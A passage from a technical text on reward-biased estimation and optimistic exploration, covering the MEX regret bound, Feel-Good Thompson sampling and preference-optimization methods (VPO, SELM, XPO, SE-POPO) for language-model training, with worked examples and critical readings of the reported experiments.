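The regret proofs so far depend on the form of the model. In a bandit the bias becomes an index for each arm, in a finite Markov decision process it becomes an index for each policy, and the proof for linear systems also needs a confidence set. In *Maximize to Explore*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove a single regret bound that covers a wide range of models, including many with no usable index. They also tested their method, MEX, with neural networks on simulated robots.

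The learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, each from the same starting state, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. $J^\star(\theta)$ is now the highest expected total reward in one episode. The earlier proofs for average reward assumed that every policy eventually visits every state, since otherwise one mistake could trap the learner permanently. This assumption is unnecessary here because the learner returns to the starting state after each episode.

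### One objective, two kinds of hypothesis

Before episode $k$ the learner chooses

$$\theta_k=\arg\max_\theta\big\{J^\star(\theta)-\eta\,L_k(\theta)\big\},$$

where $L_k$ measures how badly $\theta$ fits the data from earlier episodes. She then follows the policy that is optimal for $\theta_k$.

In the model-based version, $\theta$ is a set of transition probabilities and $L_k$ is the negative log-likelihood, summed over the data. Dividing the objective by $\eta$ doesn't change its maximizer and gives

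$$\ell_k(\theta)+\frac1\eta\,J^\star(\theta).$$

So model-based MEX is RBMLE with $\alpha=1/\eta$. A large $\eta$ means a small bias, and as $\eta\to\infty$ the method becomes certainty equivalence. Kumar and Becker's bias weight grows during the run, while the weight in MEX is fixed in advance for all $T$ episodes.

The model-free version does not use transition probabilities. A candidate is a set of functions $Q_h(x,u)$, which estimate the total reward from step $h$ onward if the learner takes action $u$ in state $x$ and acts optimally afterwards. The candidate's optimal value is $\max_u Q_1(x_1,u)$, which can be computed without planning. The true functions satisfy the Bellman equation, which says that $Q_h(x,u)$ equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of $\max_{u'}Q_{h+1}(x',u')$ at the next state $x'$. The loss is the squared violation of this equation in the data, minus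 the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves against the same targets.

We constructed a small example to show what the subtraction does. The first step of an episode gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The true value at the start is 0.5, but the observed targets are 1 and 0, so the true value function has an average squared error of 0.25. A false candidate that also values the start at 0.5, but values the two later states at 0.75 and 0.25, has an error of 0.0625 at each step, or 0.125 in total, so plain least squares would select it. Subtracting the best achievable error at each step leaves 0 for the true value function and 0.0625 for the false candidate.

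This loss is not a likelihood because its targets change with the candidate, so the model-free version only resembles RBMLE. While the model-based version requires the class to contain the true model, the model-free version also requires that putting any function from the class into the right side of the Bellman equation gives another function in the class.

### The regret bound in two parts

Write $\pi_k$ for the policy that is optimal for $\theta_k$. The regret over $T$ episodes splits into

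$$\sum_{k=1}^T\big[J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})-J^\star(\theta_k)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^T\big[J^\star(\theta_k)-J(\pi_k,\theta_{\text{true}})\big].$$

The first sum measures how much the estimates underestimate the optimal value, and the second measures how much they overestimate the value of the policies the learner follows. We use the model-based version and track constants that the paper leaves unspecified.

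For the first sum, compare the objective at the estimate and at the truth. The estimate is the maximizer, so

$$J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})-J^\star(\theta_k)\ \le\ \frac{\ell_k(\theta_k)-\ell_k(\theta_{\text{true}})}{\alpha}.$$

The proofs for Markov chains and linear systems used the same inequality. What remains is to bound how much better than the truth a false model can fit. The confidence sets in the first section did this with the likelihood ratio, and Liu and colleagues take its square root instead. If the truth predicts the next state with probabilities $p$ and the rival with probabilities $q$, the expected factor by which the square root changes is

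$$\sum_y\sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}=1-\tfrac12\sum_y\big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\big)^2.$$

The amount subtracted from 1 is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions. The root therefore shrinks on average whenever the rival predicts something different. If the class $\Theta$ is finite, it follows with probability at least $1-\delta$ that, for all $k$ and $\theta$,

$$\ell_k(\theta)-\ell_k(\theta_{\text{true}})\ \le\ 2C-2E_k(\theta),\qquad C=H\log\frac H\delta+\log|\Theta|,$$

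where $E_k(\theta)$ adds up the expected squared Hellinger distances over all earlier episodes. Summing over episodes bounds the first part of the regret by

$$\frac{2CT}{\alpha}-\frac2\alpha\sum_k E_k(\theta_k).$$

The negative term pays for the second part. A model that agrees with all the earlier data but overrates its own policy must be wrong about something that earlier policies did not reveal. Following its policy reveals the error, and later estimates have to take it into account. A number $G$, the generalized eluder coefficient, limits how often this can happen. By definition, for every $\mu>0$,

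$$\sum_k\big[J^\star(\theta_k)-J(\pi_k,\theta_{\text{true}})\big]\ \le\ \frac\mu2\sum_kE_k(\theta_k)+\frac{G}{2\mu}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

With $\mu=4/\alpha$, the sums of $E_k$ cancel when we add the two parts. The regret is then at most

$$\frac{2CT}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha G}{8}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The first term comes from too little optimism and the second from too much. The theorem sets $\eta=\sqrt{G/CT}$, or $\alpha=\sqrt{CT/G}$, which makes these two terms about $2.1\sqrt{GCT}$. Mei and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to preference data.

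The bound is useful only if $G$ is small. Zhong and colleagues, who introduced the coefficient in 2022, showed that it is small for almost every kind of decision process that theorists know how to learn efficiently. For transition probabilities that are linear in $d$ parameters, $G$ is of order $dH^2$ up to logarithms, and the regret is of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$. A finite process with 20 states and 20 actions is a special case with $d=8{,}000$. If $H=10$, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret, $HT$, only after 640 million episodes, even with all constants and logarithms set to 1. The theorem establishes the rate at which regret grows, but like the earlier theorems it gives little information about regret over a run of practical length.

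For some problem classes, the theorem also requires random exploration. To collect data for step $h$, the learner follows its policy up to that step and then takes a uniformly random action. The regret still measures the policy the learner would recommend, not the one it runs, so the bound shows how fast it learns a good policy, but it may collect less reward while learning.

### Why the bound needs no gap

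Kumar and Becker's argument shows that the learner eventually stops choosing models that undervalue the problem. It does not show when this happens, because it relies on a finite but unknown bound on how much better a wrong model can fit the data than the true one. MEX replaces this bound with $2C$, which holds for every candidate and every episode at once. The learner may still choose models that undervalue the problem throughout the run, but never by more than $2C/\alpha$.

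The same change removes the gap $\Delta$ from the analysis. The bandit proofs of logarithmic regret need the remaining undervaluation to be smaller than $\Delta$. In MEX, it may be larger and determine the choice in every episode. It adds at most $2C/\alpha$ to the regret per episode, so with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt T$ the total is at most of order $\sqrt T$. With a weight of order $\log T$, the same bound would be of order $T/\log T$, and only a known gap could lower it. When the gap is wide, however, the larger weight makes the learner try the worse options much more often than necessary, as the weight $\sqrt t$ did in the two-arm Markov chain.

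The bound also doesn't depend on the smallest transition probability, $p_{\min}$. The proof by Mete and colleagues compares the true model with the observed frequencies, and its bound on the true model's loss of fit contains $1/p_{\min}$. The square-root argument compares the true model only with other candidates and works however small the probabilities are. For episodic problems, MEX therefore has the kind of bound that Mete and colleagues list as an open problem for long-run average reward. But the learner must know $T$ in advance. If she continues long after $T$ with the same weight, she can settle permanently on a wrong model, as she could in the two-arm example with $\alpha$ fixed at 10.

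### A minus sign that explores

Liu and colleagues extend MEX to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner controls both players and fits two models before each episode. The first maximizes $J^\star(\theta)-\eta L_k(\theta)$, where $J^\star$ is now the value to the first player when both play optimally, and it determines that player's policy. The second maximizes

$$-J^\dagger(\theta)-\eta L_k(\theta),$$

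where $J^\dagger(\theta)$ is what the first player's policy earns under $\theta$ against the best possible opponent. This fit favours models in which the opponent does well, and the second player then acts on it, looking for weaknesses in the first player's policy.

The objective subtracts the value here, but its purpose is exploration. If the opponent's supposed advantage is an error, the next episode produces data against it. Whether an objective is pessimistic in the usual sense therefore depends on the sign, whose value it contains, and whether the learner will test the estimate.

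### How new the method is

Liu and colleagues credit Kumar and Becker with the first biased likelihood criterion but call the 1982 algorithm different from theirs, on the grounds that it estimates the model and optimizes the policy separately. This distinction is thin. Computing $J^\star(\theta)$ already means optimizing the policy for $\theta$, and maximizing jointly over models and policies,

$$\max_{\theta,\pi}\big\{\ell(\theta)+\alpha J(\pi,\theta)\big\},$$

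gives the same pair as choosing $\theta$ first and then its best policy. Their other point is stronger: the 1982 guarantee is asymptotic, and theirs holds after any given number of episodes.

Maximize to Explore also describes the settings of the later reward-biased papers (bandits, finite decision processes and linear systems) as special cases, and says its guarantee can be generalized to them. For bandits, this gives $\sqrt T$ regret rather than the logarithmic rate available when the gap is known. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to linear systems with quadratic costs, because their states are unbounded and they never restart.

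Liu and colleagues also stress that MEX is not the Lagrangian form of a search over a confidence set, because $\eta$ is fixed before any data arrive. This correctly describes the computation, since no inner loop adjusts a multiplier until the constraint holds. But the link between bias weights and confidence sets described in the first section still holds for MEX.

### Neural networks in place of the exact maximum

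The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact maximizer, but with neural networks it can only follow gradients. The practical versions of MEX also differ from the theory in other ways.

The model-based version maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_\theta(x'_i,r_i\mid x_i,u_i)+\eta'\,J(\pi,\theta)$$

alternately over the model $\theta$ and the policy $\pi$, where $n$ is the number of stored transitions and rewards are discounted. To raise the value, the gradient makes a transition more probable when it turns out better than the model expected. Liu and colleagues state that $\eta'$ corresponds to $1/\eta$, but the log-likelihood here is an average, so the bias weight on the summed log-likelihood is $\alpha=n\eta'$. With $\eta'=0.001$, their setting for most tasks, $\alpha$ is 100 after 100,000 transitions and 1,000 after a million. It grows in proportion to the data, which violates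 Kumar and Becker's second condition, so the bias never fades. They also rescale the value gradient within each batch, and this changes the effective weight again.

The model-free version changes the bias itself. Raising the value of the current policy made training unstable, so Liu and colleagues subtract the average $Q$ of a random policy, a device they take from conservative Q-learning, a method for fixed data. The bias becomes

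$$\eta'\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathbb E_{u\sim\pi}Q(x,u)-\mathbb E_{u\sim\text{random}}Q(x,u)\big],$$

averaged over stored states instead of taken at the start. Adding a constant to $Q(x,u)$ for every action $u$ leaves this difference unchanged. The practical bias therefore can't directly make a whole state look more valuable, as the theoretical one can. It widens the lead of the chosen actions over random ones. The calibration policy of Mei and colleagues removes additive constants from a reward function in much the same way.

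Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy controls the joints of a walking or running body. They used both standard tasks and sparse-reward tasks, which give a reward only when the body reaches a target speed or position. They averaged all results over five random seeds.

| | Model-free MEX | Model-based MEX |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | TD3 | MBPO |
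| $\eta'$ | 0.001 (sparse), 0.0005 (standard) | 0.0001 (hopper), 0.001 (others) |
| Target speed, hopper | 3 | 1.5 |
| Target speed, walker | 3 | 1 |
| Target speed, cheetah | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reported result, sparse tasks | TD3 fails on many, MEX does much better | MEX ahead by a stable margin |
| Reported result, standard tasks | Faster learning, higher returns | Higher final returns on the harder tasks |

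The paper shows the returns as learning curves, without a table of values. Model-based MEX differs from MBPO only in the value gradient, so MBPO is the same method with $\alpha=0$, and the difference in returns measures the effect of the bias. The comparison for linear systems isolated this effect less well because it left out plain certainty equivalence.

It is less clear how much of that effect comes from exploration. MEX also improved on the baselines in the standard tasks, which Liu and colleagues note need less exploration. They also set $\eta'$ separately for different groups of tasks, and neither baseline was designed for directed exploration. The experiments show that the bias helps these two algorithms, but not that it explores better than curiosity bonuses or ensembles of networks, which Liu and colleagues name as the usual practical alternatives.

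### Drawing a model at random

Instead of maximizing the biased objective, a learner can treat it as a log-probability and draw a model at random. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this two years before MEX. Where ordinary Thompson sampling draws from the posterior, Zhang draws from

$$p_0(\theta)\,\exp\Big\{\ell_t(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{s<t}J^\star(\theta,x_s)\Big\},$$

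where $p_0$ is the prior, $\ell_t$ is minus a multiple of the squared prediction error, and $J^\star(\theta,x_s)$ is the best mean reward that $\theta$ allows in the past context $x_s$, capped at a constant. If the context never changes, the sum is $(t-1)J^\star(\theta)$, so the bias weight is $\alpha=\lambda(t-1)$. With $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, the weight reaches order $\sqrt T$ by the end of the run. Under a flat prior, the most probable model is then the reward-biased estimate.

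Zhang shows why ordinary Thompson sampling falls short with an example that has two actions and $N$ equally likely models. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 under every model. Action 2 gives 1 under the true model and at most 0.4 under the others. The learner plays action 1 unless she draws the true model, and playing action 1 doesn't change the posterior. The probability that she never draws the true model in $T$ steps is therefore $(1-1/N)^T$. With a million models and a million steps, she has a 37% chance of never trying action 2, and her expected regret is at least 184,000.

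With the added term, the true model gains a factor of $e^{\lambda/2}$ over each rival at every step, even when she learns nothing. For $\lambda=1/\sqrt T=0.001$, it becomes as probable as all its rivals together after about 27,600 steps, by which time the regret is at most 13,800. RBMLE would choose the true model on the first step, because all the models fit equally well and any positive weight breaks the tie. Zhang notes that a large $\lambda$ that decays over time would do better here, but analyses only a constant one.

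The regret splits into the same two parts as in MEX, now averaged over the draw. If the true model is drawn from the learner's prior, the sampled model has the same optimal value as the true one on average, so the undervaluation averages to zero and ordinary Thompson sampling needs no bias. For a fixed true model, which the prior may have made very unlikely, the undervaluation may not average to zero, and the added term compensates by making the draw more optimistic. With $K$ actions and $N$ models, the resulting regret is at most $4\sqrt{(K+2)T\ln N}$, which is the best possible order. For linear bandits with $d$ features, it is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, compared with $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ in earlier results for ordinary Thompson sampling. If the class doesn't contain the true model but its best model is off by at most $\delta$, the regret bound gains a term proportional to $\delta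 T$.

Sampling has two practical advantages. The draw uses only past contexts, so the learner can prepare it before seeing the current options, whereas LinRBMLE computes a separate biased estimate for each arm. Many approximate samplers also already exist. But the maximum inside $J^\star$ removes the closed-form posteriors that make ordinary Thompson sampling fast in simple models, so Zhang uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches the target distribution by many small random steps. In his simulation the learner takes $t$ such steps at time $t$, or about 500,000 over the first 1,000 rounds. Sampling doesn't remove the problem of multiple peaks either, since a sampler can stay near the wrong one for a long time.

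The simulation is a linear bandit with 100 features, and Zhang reports lower average regret with the added term over 100 runs. The example suits the method because the coordinate that determines the best arm's value is 1, while the prior gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the true value ten standard deviations from its prior mean. By our calculation, ordinary Thompson sampling at first picks the best arm only about 2% of the time.

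## Optimistic reward fitting from online preferences

A developer whose language model keeps answering new prompts while annotators compare the answers is in much the same position as a bandit learner. If the fitted reward overrates a response, the model will produce that response, and later comparisons will correct the error. Mei and colleagues therefore use the positive sign in their method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). They say it draws on Kumar and Becker's paper, the later reward-biased papers on bandits and Markov decision processes, and *Maximize to Explore*.

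In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ gives two responses to a random prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The learner then fits a reward to all the comparisons so far by maximizing $\ell(r)+\alpha J^\star(r)$. The optimal policy for this reward becomes $\pi_{t+1}$.

### From the optimal value to a training loss

To fix the zero of the reward, without which this objective has no maximum, Mei and colleagues use the calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and consider only rewards with

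$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=0.$$

One equation is enough for all prompts, since separate constants $c(x)$ change $J^\star$ only through their average.

The same condition also makes $J^\star$ easy to compute. By the formula behind DPO, $\beta\log Z(r,x)$ equals $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for every response $y$, so we may average this difference over any distribution of responses. If we choose $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, the reward averages to zero and drops out:

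$$J^\star(r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z(r,x)\big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The optimal value now depends only on the policy. Put into the DPO objective, and without the constant term in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it gives

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^i_+\mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_+\mid x^i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^i_-\mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_-\mid x^i)}\right)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

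The bonus is therefore a penalty on the log-probability of calibration responses. Computing it requires only sample responses and their log-probabilities, whereas the bias for a Markov decision process requires planning.

If $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then $J^\star(r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)]$. This is zero when $\pi_r=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and positive otherwise, so the bonus pushes $\pi_r$ away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With uniform calibration, the two equivalent reward pairs from the first section, $(1, 0)$ and $(6, 5)$, both become $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the optimal value is 0.12.

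The choice of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ also decides which responses benefit. Raising the reward of a response $y$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises $\beta\log Z$ by $\epsilon\,\pi_r(y)$, and restoring the zero then takes away $\epsilon\,\pi_{\text{cal}}(y)$. The slope of $J^\star$ with respect to that reward is thus

$$\pi_r(y)-\pi_{\text{cal}}(y).$$

The bonus favours raising the reward of responses that the fitted policy gives more often than the calibration policy does, and lowering the reward of the others.

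### Four comparisons

A small example shows the effect. (The examples in this part and their arithmetic are our own.) Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, A and B, the reference and calibration policies are uniform, and $\beta=1$. The annotator has preferred A in three of four comparisons. In this case the policy's probability $p$ of giving A equals the fitted probability that A wins a comparison, so the objective is, up to a constant,

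$$3\log p+\log(1-p)-\frac\alpha2\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]
=\Big(3-\frac\alpha2\Big)\log p+\Big(1-\frac\alpha2\Big)\log(1-p).$$

It peaks at

$$p=\frac{3-\alpha/2}{4-\alpha}.$$

This is 0.75 with no bonus, 0.83 at $\alpha=1$ and 1 at $\alpha=2$. For larger $\alpha$ the objective has no maximum, because it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The bonus has the same effect as removing $\alpha/2$ wins from each response. A still leads by two wins, but out of fewer comparisons, so the evidence for A looks more one-sided. In a Bernoulli bandit, the bias instead turned failures into successes for one arm at a time.

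So the bonus strengthens the current favourite. If each response had won twice, the bonus would leave $p$ at 0.5 for any $\alpha$ below 4. It can't favour a less tested response, as one would expect of optimism, because both responses have been in every comparison.

Exploration requires an untested response, so we add a third response, C, and keep the reference and calibration policies uniform. The likelihood doesn't depend on C's reward. The bonus grows as that reward rises and, more slowly, as it falls. Suppose rewards must lie between $-5$ and 5 and A's lead over B stays at its fitted value of 1.1. Then $J^\star$ is about 3.9 when C's reward is 5 and 2.2 when it is $-5$. A learner that finds the exact maximum sets C's reward to 5, and the next policy gives C almost every time.

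A learner that starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient does the opposite. The first steps raise A's reward and lower B's by equal amounts. Because rewards enter the policy through an exponential, A gains more probability than B loses, and C's share falls below a third, reaching 30% when A's reward exceeds B's by 1.1. The slope for C, $\pi_r(C)-\tfrac13$, is now negative, so the bonus lowers C's reward, which makes the slope more negative. C, the untested response, then disappears from the policy.

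The calibration policy can prevent this. In experiments with language models, Mei and colleagues use the responses that lost their comparisons as $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. In this example, those responses are B three times out of four and A once. C never appears among them, so its slope is $\pi_r(C)$, which is positive, and the gradient raises its reward. This choice of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ also favours A more strongly. With only A and B and $\alpha=1$, $p$ would be 0.92 instead of 0.83.

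### The regret bound

Mei and colleagues prove their bound for rewards of the form $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with $d$ features, $\|\phi\|\le1$ and $\|\theta\|\le C$, so that every reward lies between $-C$ and $C$. With high probability, the regret after $T$ comparisons satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[J^\star(r_{\text{true}})-J(r_{\text{true}},\pi_t)\big]\ \le\ \widetilde O\!\left(e^{\,2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T}\right),\qquad \kappa=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

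where $\widetilde O$ hides logarithms. The proof follows the one for *Maximize to Explore*. With $M$ comparisons in each round, the bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt M$.

The bound grows with $\sqrt T$, as expected for a bandit with numerical rewards, but the factor in front is specific to this setting. The $2C$ in that factor arises because two rewards can differ by as much as $2C$, where the logistic curve that models the annotator's preferences is nearly flat, so a large error in the reward hardly changes the predicted preference. The $C/\beta$ arises because the proof compares responses from $\pi_t$ with responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, but the data contain only pairs from $\pi_t$. This policy may generate a response up to $e^{2C/\beta}$ times less often than the reference policy does, and the bound contains the square root of this ratio.

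| $e^{2C+C/\beta}$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C=1$ | 20 | 160,000 |
| $C=5$ | 3.3 million | $10^{26}$ |

Mei and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ in their summarization experiment. Even with $C=1$, one feature, $\kappa=1$ and no hidden constants, the bound takes 26 billion comparisons to fall below $T$, which is equivalent to a loss of 1 per round.

The theorem also prescribes the bias weight,

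$$\alpha\approx e^{-(2C+C/\beta)}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\kappa\,d\log T}}.$$

For $C=1$, $\beta=0.1$, $\kappa=1$, ten features and 60,000 comparisons, the theoretical weight is about 0.00014, which is much too small to be useful because it would leave the maximum likelihood estimate practically unchanged. In the bandit simulations, the theoretical weight was much too large.

The bound does not cover runs that use the losing responses for calibration, because Theorem 1 requires a fixed $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ that doesn't depend on the algorithm, and the set of losing responses changes as the policy changes. Each prompt also has only a few recorded losing responses, so $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ gives each of them a large probability, while the reference policy gives any particular long response a tiny one. This makes $\kappa$ extremely large.

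### Experiments with VPO

The synthetic tests follow the theory's setting more closely. One problem has ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1, and the other has 50 responses whose rewards are linear in ten features and depend on a random context. Mei and colleagues set $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, collected five comparisons per round and averaged 50 runs. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. Mei and colleagues give no rule for finding a suitable $\alpha$ in advance and leave that question for future work.

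The summarization experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and a larger PaLM 2 model in place of the annotator. The coefficient of the bonus was $\alpha_0/\sqrt{1+t}$ after $t$ training steps, with $\alpha_0$ equal to 0.01 or 0.1. If the training loss is an average over the data, as is usual, this corresponds to a bonus weight that grows roughly as $\sqrt t$ relative to the summed log-likelihood, as in the linear bandit.

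The baseline was online DPO, which gathers data the same way but has no bonus. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more during training, especially with the larger bonus. Mei and colleagues suggest that more varied data delay learning at first. After 5,000 steps, VPO did better than online DPO in direct comparison, and VPO with the larger bonus did best. The model that judged these comparisons was of the same type and size as the model that labelled the training data, so the result shows that VPO fits that annotator's preferences better, not necessarily that it writes better summaries.

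The other language-model experiment used Zephyr-7B-SFT and about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. Mei and colleagues trained on a quarter of the prompts with ordinary DPO, then ran three rounds of VPO on the rest, with the ranking model PairRM as the annotator. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed baseline, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

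| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: iterated DPO | 15.41 | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: VPO | 15.41 | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 |
| MT-Bench: iterated DPO | 7.31 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 7.46 |
| MT-Bench: VPO | 7.31 | 7.50 | 7.62 | 7.61 |

VPO is two points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval after one round and level with it after three. The best VPO score exceeds the best DPO score by 0.34 points, which is less than the standard error of roughly 1.4 points for a win rate near 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

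The early lead may not come from the bonus either. Mei and colleagues copied the DPO figures from another paper. For VPO, they built comparisons in two ways, by ranking a new answer against the two in the data set and by ranking two new answers against each other, and they report the better checkpoint. The iterated DPO figures involved no such choice. The experiment is at least compatible with exploration speeding up learning without changing the final result, but a fair test would need both methods to use the same data procedure.

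### SELM and XPO

The copied figures come from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), by Shenao Zhang and colleagues. SELM and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO), by Tengyang Xie and colleagues, both appeared in May 2024, the same month as VPO. All three methods add a value bonus to DPO.

SELM's link to the control tradition runs at least through its authors, since Shenao Zhang and Zhaoran Wang had also worked on *Maximize to Explore*. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe how SELM changes the optimal value to

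$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y')]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt no longer matters, because the constant cancels between the first two terms. The result is exactly VPO's optimal value with $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the bonus again lowers the log-probability of responses from the reference policy.

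XPO treats a response as a sequence of decisions, one per token. Its derivation replaces $\beta\log Z(r,x)$ in the equation behind DPO with the optimal value from prompt $x$, and gives the same kind of bonus. Mei and colleagues show that VPO also has a token-level form with the same loss. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so there are no transition probabilities to learn, and the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the response.

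The methods differ mainly in their theory. Mei and colleagues describe SELM as an empirical study of the bandit version, and credit XPO with a finite-time regret analysis for general function classes that also covers other deterministic decision processes. Their own theorem covers linear rewards. They regard SELM and XPO as VPO with different calibration policies.

### When one response is much better

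XPO's bound also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and Xie and colleagues left open whether any efficient method could avoid this. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of reward-based bonuses and propose a method that avoids the factor.

The difficulty comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. In an example with our own numbers, response A has a reward of 6, B has 5, and a weak response has 0. Against the weak response, A wins 99.75% of comparisons and B wins 99.33%. It takes about 2,000 comparisons for each before this difference reaches two standard errors. When A and B are compared directly, A wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. A learner should therefore compare good responses with each other, but it has no good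 responses at the start.

Chen and colleagues solve this in stages. In each stage, one response in every pair comes from a fixed policy, the sampler $\pi_{\text{sam}}$, and the other comes from the policy in training. The bonus is no longer $J^\star(r)$ but the predicted chance of beating the sampler,

$$G(r)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_r,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

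This depends only on differences in reward, so it needs no calibration policy, and it always lies between 0 and 1. At the end of the stage, the trained policy becomes the new sampler. The full method is called SE-POPO.

The proof depends on how good the sampler is. If the sampler is far below the optimum, the best response beats it almost every time. A policy that nearly matches this win rate must itself be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount of reward, so each stage makes a definite gain. Once the sampler is so good that the new responses lead it by at most 1, the logistic curve is steep enough, and the shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the shortfall in win probability, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. About $R_{\max}$ stages are enough. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best expected reward, the learner needs of the order of

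$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithms and a term for the size of the reward class. For rewards that span 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is ten million. The corresponding factor for VPO is the square of $e^{2C+C/\beta}$ with $C=5$, which is about $10^{13}$ for $\beta=1$ and $10^{52}$ for $\beta=0.1$. The two theorems make different assumptions, however. Chen and colleagues take $\beta$ smaller than the order of $1/\sqrt T$, and their main theorem has preference probabilities that are linear in the features, where Mei and colleagues have linear rewards. An appendix extends their result to more general classes.

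In support of the argument, Chen and colleagues trained iterated DPO with two sources of data. In one run both responses came from the latest policy, and in the other the opponent always came from the initial reference policy. Between rounds 2 and 3, the win rate against the reference rose from 87% to 91% in the first case and from 87% to 89% in the second. They also report that the reward distribution improved much more in the first case. (Their table shows the opposite for round 3, but it has probably swapped two entries, since the main results give the first model's reward as $-0.02$ and the table assigns that value to the second.)

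This experiment confirms that a policy learns little from weak opponents. VPO avoids them by drawing both responses from the current policy, which was the better of the two options tested. The exponential factor in VPO's bound covers the worst case, in which the policy seldom produces two good responses together. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the range of the rewards, so their experiments don't show how much that case matters in practice.

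The version of SE-POPO that they ran is also closer to VPO than the theory suggests. Computing $G$ requires fresh responses from the policy at every training step, which was too slow. They kept only the part that involves the sampler,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

and proved that for small $\beta$ the guarantee still essentially holds. Without the $\sigma$, this is VPO's bonus with the sampler as the calibration policy. The $\sigma$ limits how much any single response can contribute. In the example with four comparisons and a uniform sampler, $\alpha=2$ gives A a probability of 0.78, whereas VPO's bonus gives it 1.

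The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-SFT, prompts from UltraFeedback and three rounds of training. The table gives the results after the third.

| | Iterated DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts, training judge | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | 91.30 | 91.80 | 92.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
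| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average length on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO scores highest on every measure of quality, but it beats XPO by less than a point whenever the judge is the one used in training. Its lead is larger on AlpacaEval 2.0 with that benchmark's own judge, but Chen and colleagues say this kind of test offers little insight into how well a method works in practice. They report no repeated runs and didn't include VPO.

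Both methods with a bonus also produce longer answers. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the log-probability of sampled responses favours length. VPO's bonus lowers the same quantity, so it should have the same effect, but by the third round of the Zephyr experiment its answers were no longer than DPO's.

### Does the bonus reach unlikely responses?

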